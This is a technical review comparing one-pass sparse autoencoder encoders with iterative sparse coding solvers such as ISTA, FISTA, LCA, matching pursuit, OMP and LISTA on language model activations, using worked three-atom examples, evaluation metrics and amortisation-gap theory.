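# Iterative Sparse Inference and One-Pass Sparse Autoencoder Encoders on Language Model Activations: Accuracy and Compute

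## Sparse codes, dictionaries and the two ways to infer a code

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a language model, in the hope of splitting those states into parts a person can understand. It is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its outputs. The autoencoder learns a large set of directions, called a dictionary, and describes each internal state as a weighted sum of a few of them. Its encoder picks those few in a single forward pass, usually one matrix multiplication and a threshold. Iterative sparse inference, an older approach, also uses a dictionary but solves a new optimisation problem for each state, often through tens or hundreds of small updates. This takes more computation but can give a more accurate answer. The gain in accuracy depends heavily on the dictionary and on how accuracy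 is defined.

### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token from layer to layer. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every layer adds its output to this running vector, called the residual stream. An activation is the value of this vector at one layer and one token. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on Pythia-70M, a small open model whose activations have 512 entries. In a typical larger transformer, an activation has about 4,096 entries.

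Single entries of an activation vector are hard to interpret because many neurons respond in several unrelated contexts, a property called polysemanticity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) names superposition as one possible cause. Under superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space rather than its own neuron.

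Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in very small networks with artificial data. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

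A space of *n* dimensions can hold at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature looks like faint activity in many others, which is called interference. If features are rarely active, they are seldom active together, and the network can filter out much of the remaining noise with a nonlinear function.

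Evidence from real language models suggests superposition but does not establish it. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* describes a layer of 512 neurons that researchers decomposed into more than 4,000 features. But dictionary methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition, and polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons to give each feature its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is wrong, an encoder may still reconstruct activations well, but it is unclear what a correct code would be.

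### An activation as dictionary times code

Suppose that the hypothesis holds. Then an activation *x* with *n* entries has the form

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

where *D* is the dictionary, a matrix whose *m* columns are the atoms; *z* is the sparse code, a list of *m* weights that are nearly all zero; and ε is whatever the atoms leave unexplained. The support of the code is the set of atoms with non-zero weight. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, turn this into three conditions: there are far more atoms than dimensions, any two unit-length atoms overlap by no more than a small amount, and the support has at most *k* members, with *k* far below *m*.

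When a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, many codes can produce the same activation. The Pythia-70M experiments used 2,048 atoms for 512 dimensions, so each activation gives 512 equations for 2,048 unknown weights. If any code solves them exactly, infinitely many do. Requiring the code to be sparse can single one out, but only if no two sparse codes produce the same activation with that dictionary.

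### The one-pass encoder

A sparse autoencoder consists of two formulas:

$$z = \sigma(Wx + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first is the encoder. Each row of *W* gives one atom a score, and the function σ turns the scores into a code by setting most of them to zero. The second is the decoder, whose weights are the dictionary. Training adjusts both together on a large collection of activations to make the squared error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² small while keeping *z* sparse.

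The common designs differ mainly in σ, that is, in how they choose the support:

- ReLU keeps every positive score. Nothing in the function itself makes the code sparse, so training adds a penalty on the sum of the weights (the L1 norm).
- JumpReLU gives each atom a learned threshold. A score above the threshold passes through unchanged and a score below it becomes zero.
- TopK keeps the *k* largest scores for each activation.
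- BatchTopK keeps the *n* × *k* largest scores across a batch of *n* activations, so that some activations get more than *k* atoms and others fewer.

The L1 penalty reduces the size of the weights as well as the number that are nonzero, so a ReLU encoder tends to underestimate how strongly features are present, an error called shrinkage. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduces JumpReLU encoders, which are designed to avoid this error. Suppose one atom is present and scores 2.0, while another is absent but scores 0.3 through interference. A ReLU encoder can set the second score to zero by lowering all scores by 0.5, but it then outputs 1.5 for the first. A JumpReLU encoder with a threshold of 0.5 outputs 2.0 and 0. It separates deciding which atoms are active from estimating how active they are, and its training directly penalises the number of active atoms.

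TopK needs no sparsity penalty, but it uses the same number of atoms on an activation that carries almost no information as on one that carries a lot. BatchTopK selects atoms across a whole batch, so the number can vary between activations. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, found that their encoder used a single atom on some activations and more than 80 on others. After training, they replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold so that the code for one activation doesn't depend on the others in its batch. The threshold is the smallest positive score kept in a batch, averaged over many batches. With this change, a BatchTopK encoder behaves like a JumpReLU encoder with one threshold for all atoms.

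All four designs score every atom at the same time, so they can select atoms that are absent from the activation. For example, two unit-length atoms, A and B, might have an inner product of 0.6, and a third, C, might be orthogonal to both. If the activation contains A with weight 1 and C with weight 0.4, an encoder that scores each atom by its inner product with the activation gives A a score of 1, B a score of 0.6 and C a score of 0.4. If it keeps the two highest-scoring atoms, it keeps A and B, although B is absent. B's score comes entirely from its overlap with A, and the encoder has no step for subtracting A's contribution. Statisticians call this missing step explaining away. Training can partly compensate by making the rows of *W* differ from the atoms in ways that cancel some of the overlap, but no matrix can cancel all of it when there are more atoms than dimensions.

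### The two problems that iterative inference solves

Iterative inference starts from a statement of what the best code for an activation is, and then searches for it. There are two usual statements. The first is the lasso:

$$\min_z \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

It trades reconstruction error against the sum of absolute weights, at a rate λ that the experimenter picks. The second fixes the number of atoms outright:

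$$\min_z \; \|x - Dz\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z\|_0 \le k$$

Here ‖*z*‖₀ is the number of non-zero weights.

The lasso is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a local optimum that is worse than the global one. Under mild conditions on the dictionary, the solution is also unique. But the L1 penalty shrinks the weights toward zero. If the dictionary contains a single unit-length atom and the activation is that atom with weight *a* above λ, the lasso selects the right atom but gives it a weight of *a* − λ instead of *a*.

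The *k*-sparse problem has no such bias, but it is NP-hard (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*). There are about 3.5 × 10²⁶ ways to choose 10 atoms from 2,048, so practical solvers choose atoms greedily and may miss the best set.

Classical sparse coding allows negative weights, whereas most autoencoder encoders produce only non-negative ones, and this difference can distort comparisons between the two approaches. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an axis from "pressure too low" to "pressure too high", which takes one atom with signed weights but two with non-negative weights. If a solver can use negative weights and the encoder cannot, some of the solver's advantage may come from that difference.

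### Learning the dictionary and inferring the code

Dictionary learning is the task of finding a good *D* from many activations, and sparse inference is the task of finding a good *z* for one activation, given a dictionary. Classical methods alternate between the two, solving for the codes with the dictionary fixed and then improving the dictionary with the codes fixed. A sparse autoencoder trains its encoder and decoder together, so when its codes are poor, it is not obvious whether the encoder or the decoder is the cause.

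In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) separated the tasks by running experiments in three settings. In the first, they know the true codes and test only whether an encoder can learn to predict them. In the second, they know the true dictionary and test only inference. In the third, both are unknown, as is ordinarily the case.

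The amortisation gap belongs to sparse inference alone. "Amortised" refers to the bargain that an encoder offers: pay once, in training, for a function that then answers every query cheaply. The gap is what this costs in accuracy compared with the best code for each input, on the same dictionary. If *F* is the quantity that the solver minimises, such as the lasso objective, and *f* is the encoder, then the gap for one activation is

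$$F(f(x);\, x, D) \;-\; \min_z F(z;\, x, D)$$

This can never be negative, but it can appear negative in an experiment on the *k*-sparse problem because a greedy solver may not reach the minimum. If we measure distance from the true code instead of *F*, an encoder may actually do better than a perfect solver, since both objectives are only proxies for recovering the true code.

The literature uses the term more loosely than the definition. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also apply it to comparisons between an autoencoder and an iterative method that has a different dictionary, where the difference combines the effects of both tasks. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the strict sense, comparing a trained encoder with a greedy solver on the same frozen dictionary. The distinction matters because the main papers disagree about which part is at fault. O'Neill and colleagues find a limit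 in the encoder, while Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the larger problem and that a better solver cannot make up for it.

### Three dictionaries an experimenter might fix

To measure the gap one has to hold a dictionary still, and there are three kinds to choose from.

The true dictionary is available only for synthetic data, because the experimenter generates the activations from known atoms. In their basic setup, O'Neill and colleagues use 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, with exactly 3 active at a time and weights drawn from a normal distribution. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use up to 10,000 atoms. With the true dictionary, every error in the code comes from inference. The weakness of these tests is that the activations are exactly linear in the features, which is not guaranteed for a language model, and neither group adds noise in its basic setup.

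For real activations, the dictionary usually comes from a trained autoencoder. The experimenter freezes the decoder and replaces the encoder with a solver. Trusting such a dictionary means assuming that its atoms match things the model represents and that only the codes are in doubt. But Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features stay the same when researchers retrain an autoencoder from a different random starting point. They also describe feature absorption, in which a general atom such as "starts with S" fails to fire on the word "short" because a specific atom for "short" has taken over part of its direction. If the atoms themselves are distorted, no solver can correct this. Interventions offer some evidence in favour of an atom. If removing it from the activation removes the matching concept from the model's output, it probably stands for something real.

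The remaining kind of dictionary is learned with an iterative solver, using the alternating procedure of classical sparse coding. Its atoms are fitted to the codes that the same solver will later produce, so they don't have to suit a one-pass encoder. Trusting this dictionary still requires assuming that its atoms match the model's features. A convex inference step doesn't guarantee that, because the joint search over dictionary and codes is not convex. When such a system beats an autoencoder, the improvement may come entirely from the better dictionary. A fair test of inference would also need an encoder trained on the new dictionary.

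Even a trustworthy dictionary may not determine the codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder has an alternative that meets the same reconstruction tolerance but uses different sets of atoms on a non-negligible share of inputs. For the correct code to be unique, the atoms must also be distinct enough from one another.

### How to measure a code

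| Measure | What it is | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, often divided by the variance of the activations | Activations only |
| L0 | Number of non-zero weights in a code, averaged over activations | Activations only |
| MCC | Average absolute correlation between matched true and learned features; 1 is perfect | True codes |
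| Atom cosine | Cosine of the angle between matched true and learned atoms | True dictionary |
| Support precision | Share of the atoms in the inferred support that are truly active | True codes |
| Support recall | Share of the truly active atoms that the inferred support contains | True codes |

Using more atoms raises L0 but nearly always allows a closer fit, so comparing methods by reconstruction error means little unless their L0 is similar. Some papers also replace the original activation with its reconstruction and measure how much worse the language model then predicts text. This tests whether the lost part of the activation matters for prediction.

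The other measures need a matching step, because a learned dictionary lists its atoms in arbitrary order. MCC, the mean correlation coefficient, correlates each true feature with each learned one across many samples, uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the best one-to-one pairing, and averages over the *d* pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{(i,j)} |c_{ij}|$$

where *c*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between true feature *i* and its partner *j*. Correlation ignores scale, so MCC does not punish a method for uniform shrinkage. It also cannot tell a bad dictionary from bad inference, which is why Barin-Pacela and colleagues report the other measures beside it. A low atom cosine points to the dictionary. A high cosine with a low MCC points to the encoder. Precision and recall then show what kind of mistake the encoder makes: one that switches on 100 atoms when 10 are present, and includes all 10,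 has perfect recall and a precision of 0.1.

Only the first two rows of the table are available for real activations, so researchers use indirect tests. The main one is sparse probing, in which they check whether a simple classifier can detect a known concept from the code.

### From solvers to encoders and back

In the 1990s, sparse coding meant solving for a code separately for each input. Olshausen and Field used it in 1996 to learn dictionaries for natural images, and the results resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex. Signal-processing researchers developed solvers for fixed dictionaries in the same decade, and in 2010 Gregor and LeCun trained networks to approximate such a solver's output in a few steps. When Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and Huben and colleagues brought dictionary learning to language models, they used trained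 encoders. The main argument for trained encoders was scale. Barez and colleagues write that finding a code separately for each activation "does not scale to modern language models". Researchers returned to solvers in 2024. Nanda and colleagues kept an autoencoder's dictionary but replaced its encoder with a solver at test time, which they called inference-time optimisation, and O'Neill and colleagues proved that a one-pass encoder must sometimes miss codes that a solver could find.

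## How the iterative algorithms work

Iterative solvers and one-pass encoders both start by scoring every atom against the activation. A solver then subtracts the part of the activation that its current code already reconstructs and scores the atoms again against the remainder. The algorithms below differ mainly in how they use each new set of scores to change the code.

### Three atoms in a plane

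A dictionary small enough to work through by hand has three unit-length atoms in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that any two of them have an inner product of −0.5. Codes are non-negative, as in most sparse autoencoders. The true code is (1, 0.4, 0), which makes the activation

$$x = d_1 + 0.4\,d_2$$

The inner products of the three atoms with *x* are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7. Atom 2 is present and contributes 0.4 to its own inner product, but atom 1 points partly away from it and contributes −0.5. An encoder that projects onto the atoms and applies a ReLU therefore outputs (0.8, 0, 0), which misses atom 2 and underestimates atom 1. A trained encoder doesn't have to use the atoms as its rows, so this example alone doesn't show that one-pass encoders fail in general.

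A solver can recover atom 2 because it scores the residual, *x* − *Dz*, instead of the activation:

$$D^\top(x - Dz) = D^\top x - D^\top D\,z$$

The Gram matrix *D*ᵀ*D* holds the inner products between atoms. Its off-diagonal entries correct each atom's score for the atoms already in the code. With *z* = (0.8, 0, 0), the scores change from (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) to (0, 0.3, −0.3), and atom 2 now has the highest score.

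This correction is how sparse coding implements explaining away. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a lawn that could be wet from either rain or a sprinkler. A wet roof is direct evidence only for rain, but once rain accounts for the wet grass, the sprinkler becomes less likely. Atoms with a positive inner product compete in the same way. In the earlier example, atoms A and B have an inner product of 0.6, and subtracting A reduces B's score from 0.6 to zero. The atoms in the plane have negative inner products, so the same subtraction raises a score that was too low.

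### ISTA

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) solves the lasso. Each step moves the code in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest and then applies the penalty:

$$z \leftarrow S_{\lambda/L}\!\left(z + \tfrac{1}{L}D^\top(x - Dz)\right), \qquad S_\theta(u) = \max(u - \theta,\, 0)$$

*S* is the soft threshold, here in its non-negative form. The signed form moves every weight towards zero by θ, stopping at zero. *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding* (2012) gives the update with this scaling, where *L* is the largest eigenvalue of *D*ᵀ*D*.

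The penalty needs separate treatment because it has a corner at zero, where it has no gradient. ISTA replaces the squared-error term with a simpler bowl-shaped function that touches it at the current code and has curvature *L* in every direction. No direction of the real function curves more steeply than that, so the bowl never lies below it. The bowl plus the penalty is easy to minimise, because the problem splits into one small problem per weight:

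$$\min_{z_i \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}(z_i - u_i)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{L} z_i$$

where *u* is the code after the gradient step. The answer is *u*ᵢ − λ/*L* if that is positive and zero otherwise, which is the soft threshold. Since the bowl lies on or above the real function, a step can never increase the lasso objective.

Iteration is needed because the atoms overlap. If they were all perpendicular, *D*ᵀ*D* would be the identity and *L* would be 1, so a single step from zero would solve the problem exactly. *An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint* (Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol, 2004) shows more generally that the problem separates when the operator is diagonal in the chosen basis and needs an iterative method otherwise. A dictionary of 2,048 unit-length atoms in 512 dimensions has *L* of at least 4, because the eigenvalues of *D*ᵀ*D* add up to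 2,048 and at most 512 of them are non-zero. The step size 1/*L* is therefore at most a quarter.

For the three atoms, *L* is 1.5. With a penalty of 0.05, ISTA starting from zero gives:

| Step | Code |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0.67, 0.07, 0) |
| 3 | (0.74, 0.14, 0) |
| 4 | (0.80, 0.20, 0) |
| Limit | (0.90, 0.30, 0) |

The first step is a one-pass encoder that projects the input onto scaled atoms, adds a negative bias and applies a ReLU. Like plain projection, it misses atom 2. Atom 2 first gets a nonzero weight at the second step, when half of atom 1 has been subtracted. After that, the distance to the limit shrinks by a third at each step, and both weights are within 0.01 of their final values after ten steps.

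The limit has the right support but the wrong weights. Both fall short of the true code by 0.1, which is the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. An isolated atom would lose only 0.05, the size of the penalty. These two lose twice as much because they partly cancel each other: reducing both together saves penalty at little cost in reconstruction. For a support *S* whose atoms are linearly independent, and as long as the support stays the same, the loss in each weight is the corresponding entry of

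$$\lambda\,(D_S^\top D_S)^{-1}\mathbf{1}$$

so shrinkage depends on which other atoms are active, and no single correction factor can undo it.

ISTA revises every weight at every step, so it can drop an atom that was included by mistake. For example, one step from the wrong code (0.8, 0, 0.3) gives (0.87, 0.27, 0), which removes atom 3 and adds atom 2. The starting point affects only how long the search takes. *Discrete and Continuous-time Soft-Thresholding with Dynamic Inputs* (2014) reviews proofs that ISTA converges to the solution from any initial code, usually provided the step size is below 2/*L*.

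### FISTA

ISTA can be very slow when atoms overlap strongly. The squared error is then nearly flat in some directions, and a step size safe for the steepest direction makes little progress along the flat ones. Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, introduced FISTA, which adds momentum. It takes the same gradient and threshold step, but from a point *y* a little further along the line of its last move:

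$$y_{k+1} = z_k + \frac{t_k - 1}{t_{k+1}}\,(z_k - z_{k-1}), \qquad t_{k+1} = \frac{1 + \sqrt{1 + 4t_k^2}}{2}$$

With *t*₁ = 1, the momentum factor starts at 0, then rises to 0.28 and 0.43, and approaches 1. If successive steps keep pointing the same way, as they do along a flat direction, the moves build up. Beck and Teboulle proved these bounds on how far the objective *F* can be from its minimum *F*\* after *k* steps:

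$$\text{ISTA: } F(z_k) - F^* \le \frac{L\|z_0 - z^*\|^2}{2k}, \qquad \text{FISTA: } F(z_k) - F^* \le \frac{2L\|z_0 - z^*\|^2}{(k+1)^2}$$

ISTA needs 5,000 steps to guarantee an error of at most one ten-thousandth of *L*‖*z*₀ − *z*\*‖², while FISTA needs 141. FISTA adds negligible work per step because it still computes only one gradient.

Their experiments on blurred photographs showed a similar difference. On one test image, ISTA lowered the objective to 0.245 after 1,000 steps, while FISTA reached 0.240 after 100. In a noise-free test without a penalty, where they knew the optimum, FISTA needed 275 steps to match 10,000 steps of ISTA. These problems were extremely ill-conditioned, which favours momentum. In the three-atom example, FISTA is only slightly ahead after three steps, at (0.77, 0.17, 0) compared with (0.74, 0.14, 0) for ISTA.

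FISTA solves the same problem as ISTA, so it has the same limit and shrinkage. It also revises all weights and can drop atoms. But it loses ISTA's guarantee that the objective never rises, because momentum can carry it past the minimum. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use FISTA, normally starting from a code of zeros, as their main solver for language model activations.

### The locally competitive algorithm

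The locally competitive algorithm (LCA), which Rozell and colleagues proposed as a biologically plausible form of sparse coding, gives each atom a unit with an internal state *u*ᵢ that changes continuously:

$$\tau\,\dot{u}_i = d_i^\top x - u_i - \sum_{j \ne i} (d_i^\top d_j)\,a_j, \qquad a_i = S_\lambda(u_i)$$

The first term drives the unit according to how well its atom matches the activation. The second makes the state decay. The sum makes each active unit suppress the units whose atoms overlap positively with its own, which is a circuit form of explaining away. A unit below its threshold outputs zero and has no effect on the others. The outputs *a* are the code, and τ sets how fast the states change.

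In the three-atom example, the drives are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, and the states settle at 0.95, 0.35 and −0.1. Subtracting the threshold of 0.05 and setting negative results to zero gives outputs of (0.9, 0.3, 0), which is again the lasso solution. The solutions match because simulating the equation in time steps of length τ is exactly ISTA with a step size of 1. For a large overcomplete dictionary, a step size of 1 would make the simulation diverge, so practical versions use shorter time steps.

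Like ISTA, LCA adjusts all weights throughout and drops an atom when its state falls below the threshold. Changing the threshold function changes the problem LCA solves. A hard threshold avoids shrinkage because it leaves the surviving weights at full size, but it makes the problem non-convex, so LCA can settle in a poor local optimum. *WARP-LCA* (2024) identifies local optima and the need for hundreds of iterations as the algorithm's two main weaknesses.

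The main attraction of LCA is that it suits neuromorphic chips, which are built from many small neuron-like units that communicate locally. Each LCA unit needs only its own drive and the outputs of the units that overlap with it. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) uses LCA as a benchmark for one such chip. LCA mostly loses this advantage on the graphics processors that run language models.

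### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit has no penalty. It builds the code one atom at a time, as a greedy attempt at the *k*-sparse problem. Blumensath and Davies (2008), in *Gradient Pursuits*, set out the steps:

1. Score all atoms against the residual, which at the start is the whole activation.
2. Pick the atom with the largest score.
3. Add that score to the atom's weight.
4. Subtract the same amount of the atom from the residual, and repeat.

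For a unit-length atom, the score equals the change in weight that most reduces the squared error, so step 3 needs no search. The version for signed codes picks the largest absolute score, and the non-negative version picks the largest positive score.

On the three atoms, the first step picks atom 1 with weight 0.8. The residual scores are then (0, 0.3, −0.3), so the second step picks atom 2 with weight 0.3, giving (0.8, 0.3, 0). Matching pursuit has found the right support, but atom 1 still has the weight it received before atom 2 was picked. This resembles the shrinkage of the lasso, but it happens because the algorithm sets each weight before it has found the whole support.

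The algorithm can revise an earlier weight only by picking the same atom again. In this example, the third step picks atom 1 again and raises its weight to 0.95, and the fourth raises atom 2's weight to 0.375. Each step reduces the squared error to a quarter of its previous value, so the code approaches (1, 0.4, 0) but never reaches it.

Matching pursuit has no step for dropping an atom. In the non-negative version, weights can only grow, so a wrongly chosen atom keeps at least the weight it first received. In the signed version, a later step can reduce that weight, but it returns to exactly zero only by chance.

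The sign rule can change which code the algorithm finds. At the second step, atoms 2 and 3 have scores of 0.3 and −0.3, which tie in absolute value under signed matching pursuit. If the algorithm picks atom 3, it moves toward the code (0.6, 0, −0.4), which reproduces the activation perfectly because the three atoms sum to zero. The signed lasso favors this code over the true one because its absolute weights sum to 1.0 instead of 1.4. Only the requirement that weights be non-negative rules it out.

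Blumensath and Davies quote a theorem that gives a sufficient condition for a pursuit method to pick only true atoms. For every atom outside the true support, the weighted sum of true atoms that comes closest to it must have absolute weights that total at most 1. In this example, atom 3 equals minus atom 1 minus atom 2, so the total is 2 and the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to the signed version.

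### Orthogonal matching pursuit

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) picks atoms in the same way, but after each pick it refits the weights of all the atoms chosen so far by least squares:

$$z_S = \arg\min_{w}\, \|x - D_S w\|_2^2$$

where *S* is the current support. In the example, the first step again gives (0.8, 0, 0). The second adds atom 2, and refitting on the two atoms gives (1, 0.4, 0), the true code. The first weight rises from 0.8 to 1 because the fit now allows for the part of atom 1 that atom 2 cancels.

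After each refit, the residual is perpendicular to every chosen atom, so those atoms all score zero and OMP never picks the same atom twice. In matching pursuit, only the atom just picked is certain to score zero, so the algorithm can pick earlier atoms again.

Refitting corrects the weights but not the choice of atoms. Suppose an activation is the sum of two perpendicular atoms, P and Q, each with weight 1, and the dictionary also contains an atom M whose inner product with each is 0.6. M scores 1.2, while P and Q score 1, so OMP picks M first. If it is limited to two atoms, it ends with M at 0.94 and P (or Q, since they tie) at 0.44. A third step would add the missing atom and the refit would set M's weight to exactly zero, but M would still have used one of the three selections. The lasso with a penalty of 0.05 also includes M, but its weights are closer to the true ones, at about 0.93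 each for P and Q and 0.04 for M.

The same refit also works after other algorithms. If we take the support from the lasso solution (0.9, 0.3, 0), discard its weights and fit new ones by least squares, we again get (1, 0.4, 0). This removes the shrinkage and keeps the lasso's choice of atoms. It also separates errors in the weights from other errors, since any error left after the refit comes from the support or the dictionary.

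### Gradient pursuit

Exact refitting becomes demanding as the support grows. Efficient versions of OMP keep a factorisation of the chosen atoms in memory and update it with each pick, and Blumensath and Davies wanted an algorithm that needed less storage. Their gradient pursuit replaces the full refit with one gradient step on all the chosen weights. The direction *g* consists of the scores of the chosen atoms, which the algorithm has already computed in order to make its pick. The best step length also has a simple formula:

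$$z_S \leftarrow z_S + \alpha\, g, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\langle r,\, D_S\, g\rangle}{\|D_S\, g\|^2}$$

where *r* is the residual. Gradient pursuit therefore revises all earlier weights at every step, but usually doesn't bring them all the way to the least-squares fit. It aims at the same *k*-sparse problem as OMP, and it too has no rule for removing an atom.

Because the refit is incomplete, an atom already in the support can still have the highest score. Blumensath and Davies let the algorithm pick it again. The high score is a sign that the weights need more adjustment, so the algorithm takes another step to update them before adding a new atom.

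In the three-atom example, gradient pursuit gives the same codes as matching pursuit, because only one of the chosen atoms has a non-zero score at each step. The two methods can diverge once the support has three atoms. Blumensath and Davies also describe a version that uses conjugate gradients, in which each step preserves the progress of earlier ones. This version is mathematically equivalent to OMP. In the example, its second step moves both weights together, in the ratio 0.15 to 0.3, and arrives at (1, 0.4, 0). Nanda and colleagues chose ordinary gradient pursuit for their inference-time optimisation of language model autoencoders.

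### LISTA

Learned ISTA, or LISTA, lies between a solver and an encoder. We can rearrange the ISTA update so that the activation and the current code appear separately:

$$z \leftarrow S_{\lambda/L}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{L}D^\top x + \left(I - \tfrac{1}{L}D^\top D\right) z\right)$$

Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, kept this structure but replaced its fixed parts with trained ones:

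$$z_{t+1} = S_\theta\!\left(E x + M z_t\right)$$

The matrices *E* and *M* and the thresholds θ are parameters of a network with a small, fixed number of these steps. Training adjusts them so that the final output is close to the code an exact solver would find. The matrix *M* feeds the current code back into the scores, which implements explaining away. In the three-atom example, every entry of ISTA's version of this matrix is 1/3. After the first step produces (0.5, 0, 0), the matrix adds 0.17 to each score, which lifts atom 2 over the threshold.

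With one step from zero, *M* has no effect and LISTA is an ordinary one-pass encoder. With two or more steps, it can correct its first guess. Training lets LISTA take steps that suit typical inputs, whereas ISTA has to take steps that are safe for all inputs. A related network is based on coordinate descent, which updates one weight at a time. Gregor and LeCun report that it reaches the same approximation error as the original solver with a tenth of the computation. They describe the network as performing "approximate explaining away".

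At each step, LISTA revises all weights and can drop an atom. It approximates lasso solutions for activations like those in its training data, rather than solving the lasso for each new activation, and more running time won't improve a poor answer because the number of steps is fixed. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore class it as amortised inference, alongside sparse autoencoders. Gregor and LeCun suggest using its output as a starting point for an exact solver, which would correct the remaining errors.

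Later variants change the threshold. *Semi-Unified Sparse Dictionary Learning with Learnable Top-K LISTA and FISTA Encoders* (Lin, Yan and Tran, 2025) replaces the soft threshold with a rule that keeps only the *K* largest weights at each step. Every code therefore has at most *K* atoms, and the thresholding doesn't shrink the weights it keeps. The support can still change between steps because the algorithm selects the weights again each time.

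### What sets L0, and why it has to match

In the lasso, the penalty controls L0 indirectly. In the three-atom example, any penalty below 0.2 gives a code with two atoms, with weights 1 − 2λ and 0.4 − 2λ. Between 0.2 and 0.8, only atom 1 remains, and from 0.8 upwards the code is empty. The same penalty can give different L0 on different activations, so experimenters usually try several values until the average L0 reaches their target. Penalty values from different papers may not be directly comparable. For example, Beck and Teboulle minimise the full squared error instead of half of it, so a penalty of 0.05 here corresponds to 0.1 in their notation.

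The number of steps controls L0 more directly in pursuit methods than in ISTA and FISTA. OMP adds one atom per step. Matching pursuit and gradient pursuit may pick an old atom again, so their L0 can be lower than the number of steps. Pursuit methods can instead stop when the residual is small enough, which gives simple activations fewer atoms than complicated ones. In ISTA and FISTA, the number of steps determines how close the code gets to the lasso solution, and stopping early can leave the support too small or too large.

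The same example shows that these settings can distort a comparison with an encoder. In it, the lasso objective uses half the squared error and a penalty of 0.05.

| Method | Code | L0 | Squared error | Lasso objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection and ReLU | (0.8, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.12 | 0.100 |
| Matching pursuit, one step | (0.8, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.12 | 0.100 |
| Matching pursuit, two steps | (0.8, 0.3, 0) | 2 | 0.03 | 0.070 |
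| OMP, two steps | (1, 0.4, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0.070 |
| Lasso | (0.9, 0.3, 0) | 2 | 0.01 | 0.065 |

Two steps of matching pursuit cut the error by three quarters compared with the encoder, but with one atom each, the two methods produce the same code. The reduction in this case comes with the second atom, and an encoder allowed to use more atoms might have achieved some of it too. A difference in the number of atoms can also favor the encoder. On real activations, a solver restricted to 20 atoms may reconstruct worse than an encoder that uses 60, even if the solver chooses its 20 better.

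Comparing methods at the same L0 does not remove the effect of shrinkage on their errors. The two-atom codes from matching pursuit, OMP and the lasso have the same support, so their errors differ only because of their weights. The lasso solution also has a lower objective (0.065) than the true code (0.070), so the lowest objective does not identify the true code. The fairest test of how well methods identify which atoms are present matches L0, refits every method's weights by least squares under the same sign rule, and then compares the errors.

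## What the theory proves about one-pass encoders

The three-atom example showed a failure for only one choice of encoder weights. A proof that one-pass encoding itself is limited has to cover every choice. O'Neill and colleagues gave such a proof for exact codes, and Vafaii and colleagues gave one for the probability that a feature is present. Both proofs assume that the dictionary is correct, so they concern only inference. They matter only if the activation contains enough information to determine its code.

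### How many dimensions recovery needs

Compressed sensing is the study of when a small number of measurements determines a long but sparse list of numbers. Here the measurements are the *n* entries of an activation, and the list is a code over *m* atoms with at most *k* non-zero weights. The usual condition on the dictionary is the restricted isometry property. A dictionary *D* has this property of order *s*, with constant δₛ below 1, if

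$$(1-\delta_s)\|z\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|Dz\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta_s)\|z\|_2^2$$

for every code *z* with at most *s* non-zero weights. In other words, *D* nearly preserves the lengths of sparse codes.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues explain why the property matters at order 2*k*. If two *k*-sparse codes produced the same activation, *D* would map their difference, which has at most 2*k* non-zero weights, to zero. The property rules this out unless the two codes are identical. The three atoms in a plane lack the property because they sum to zero.

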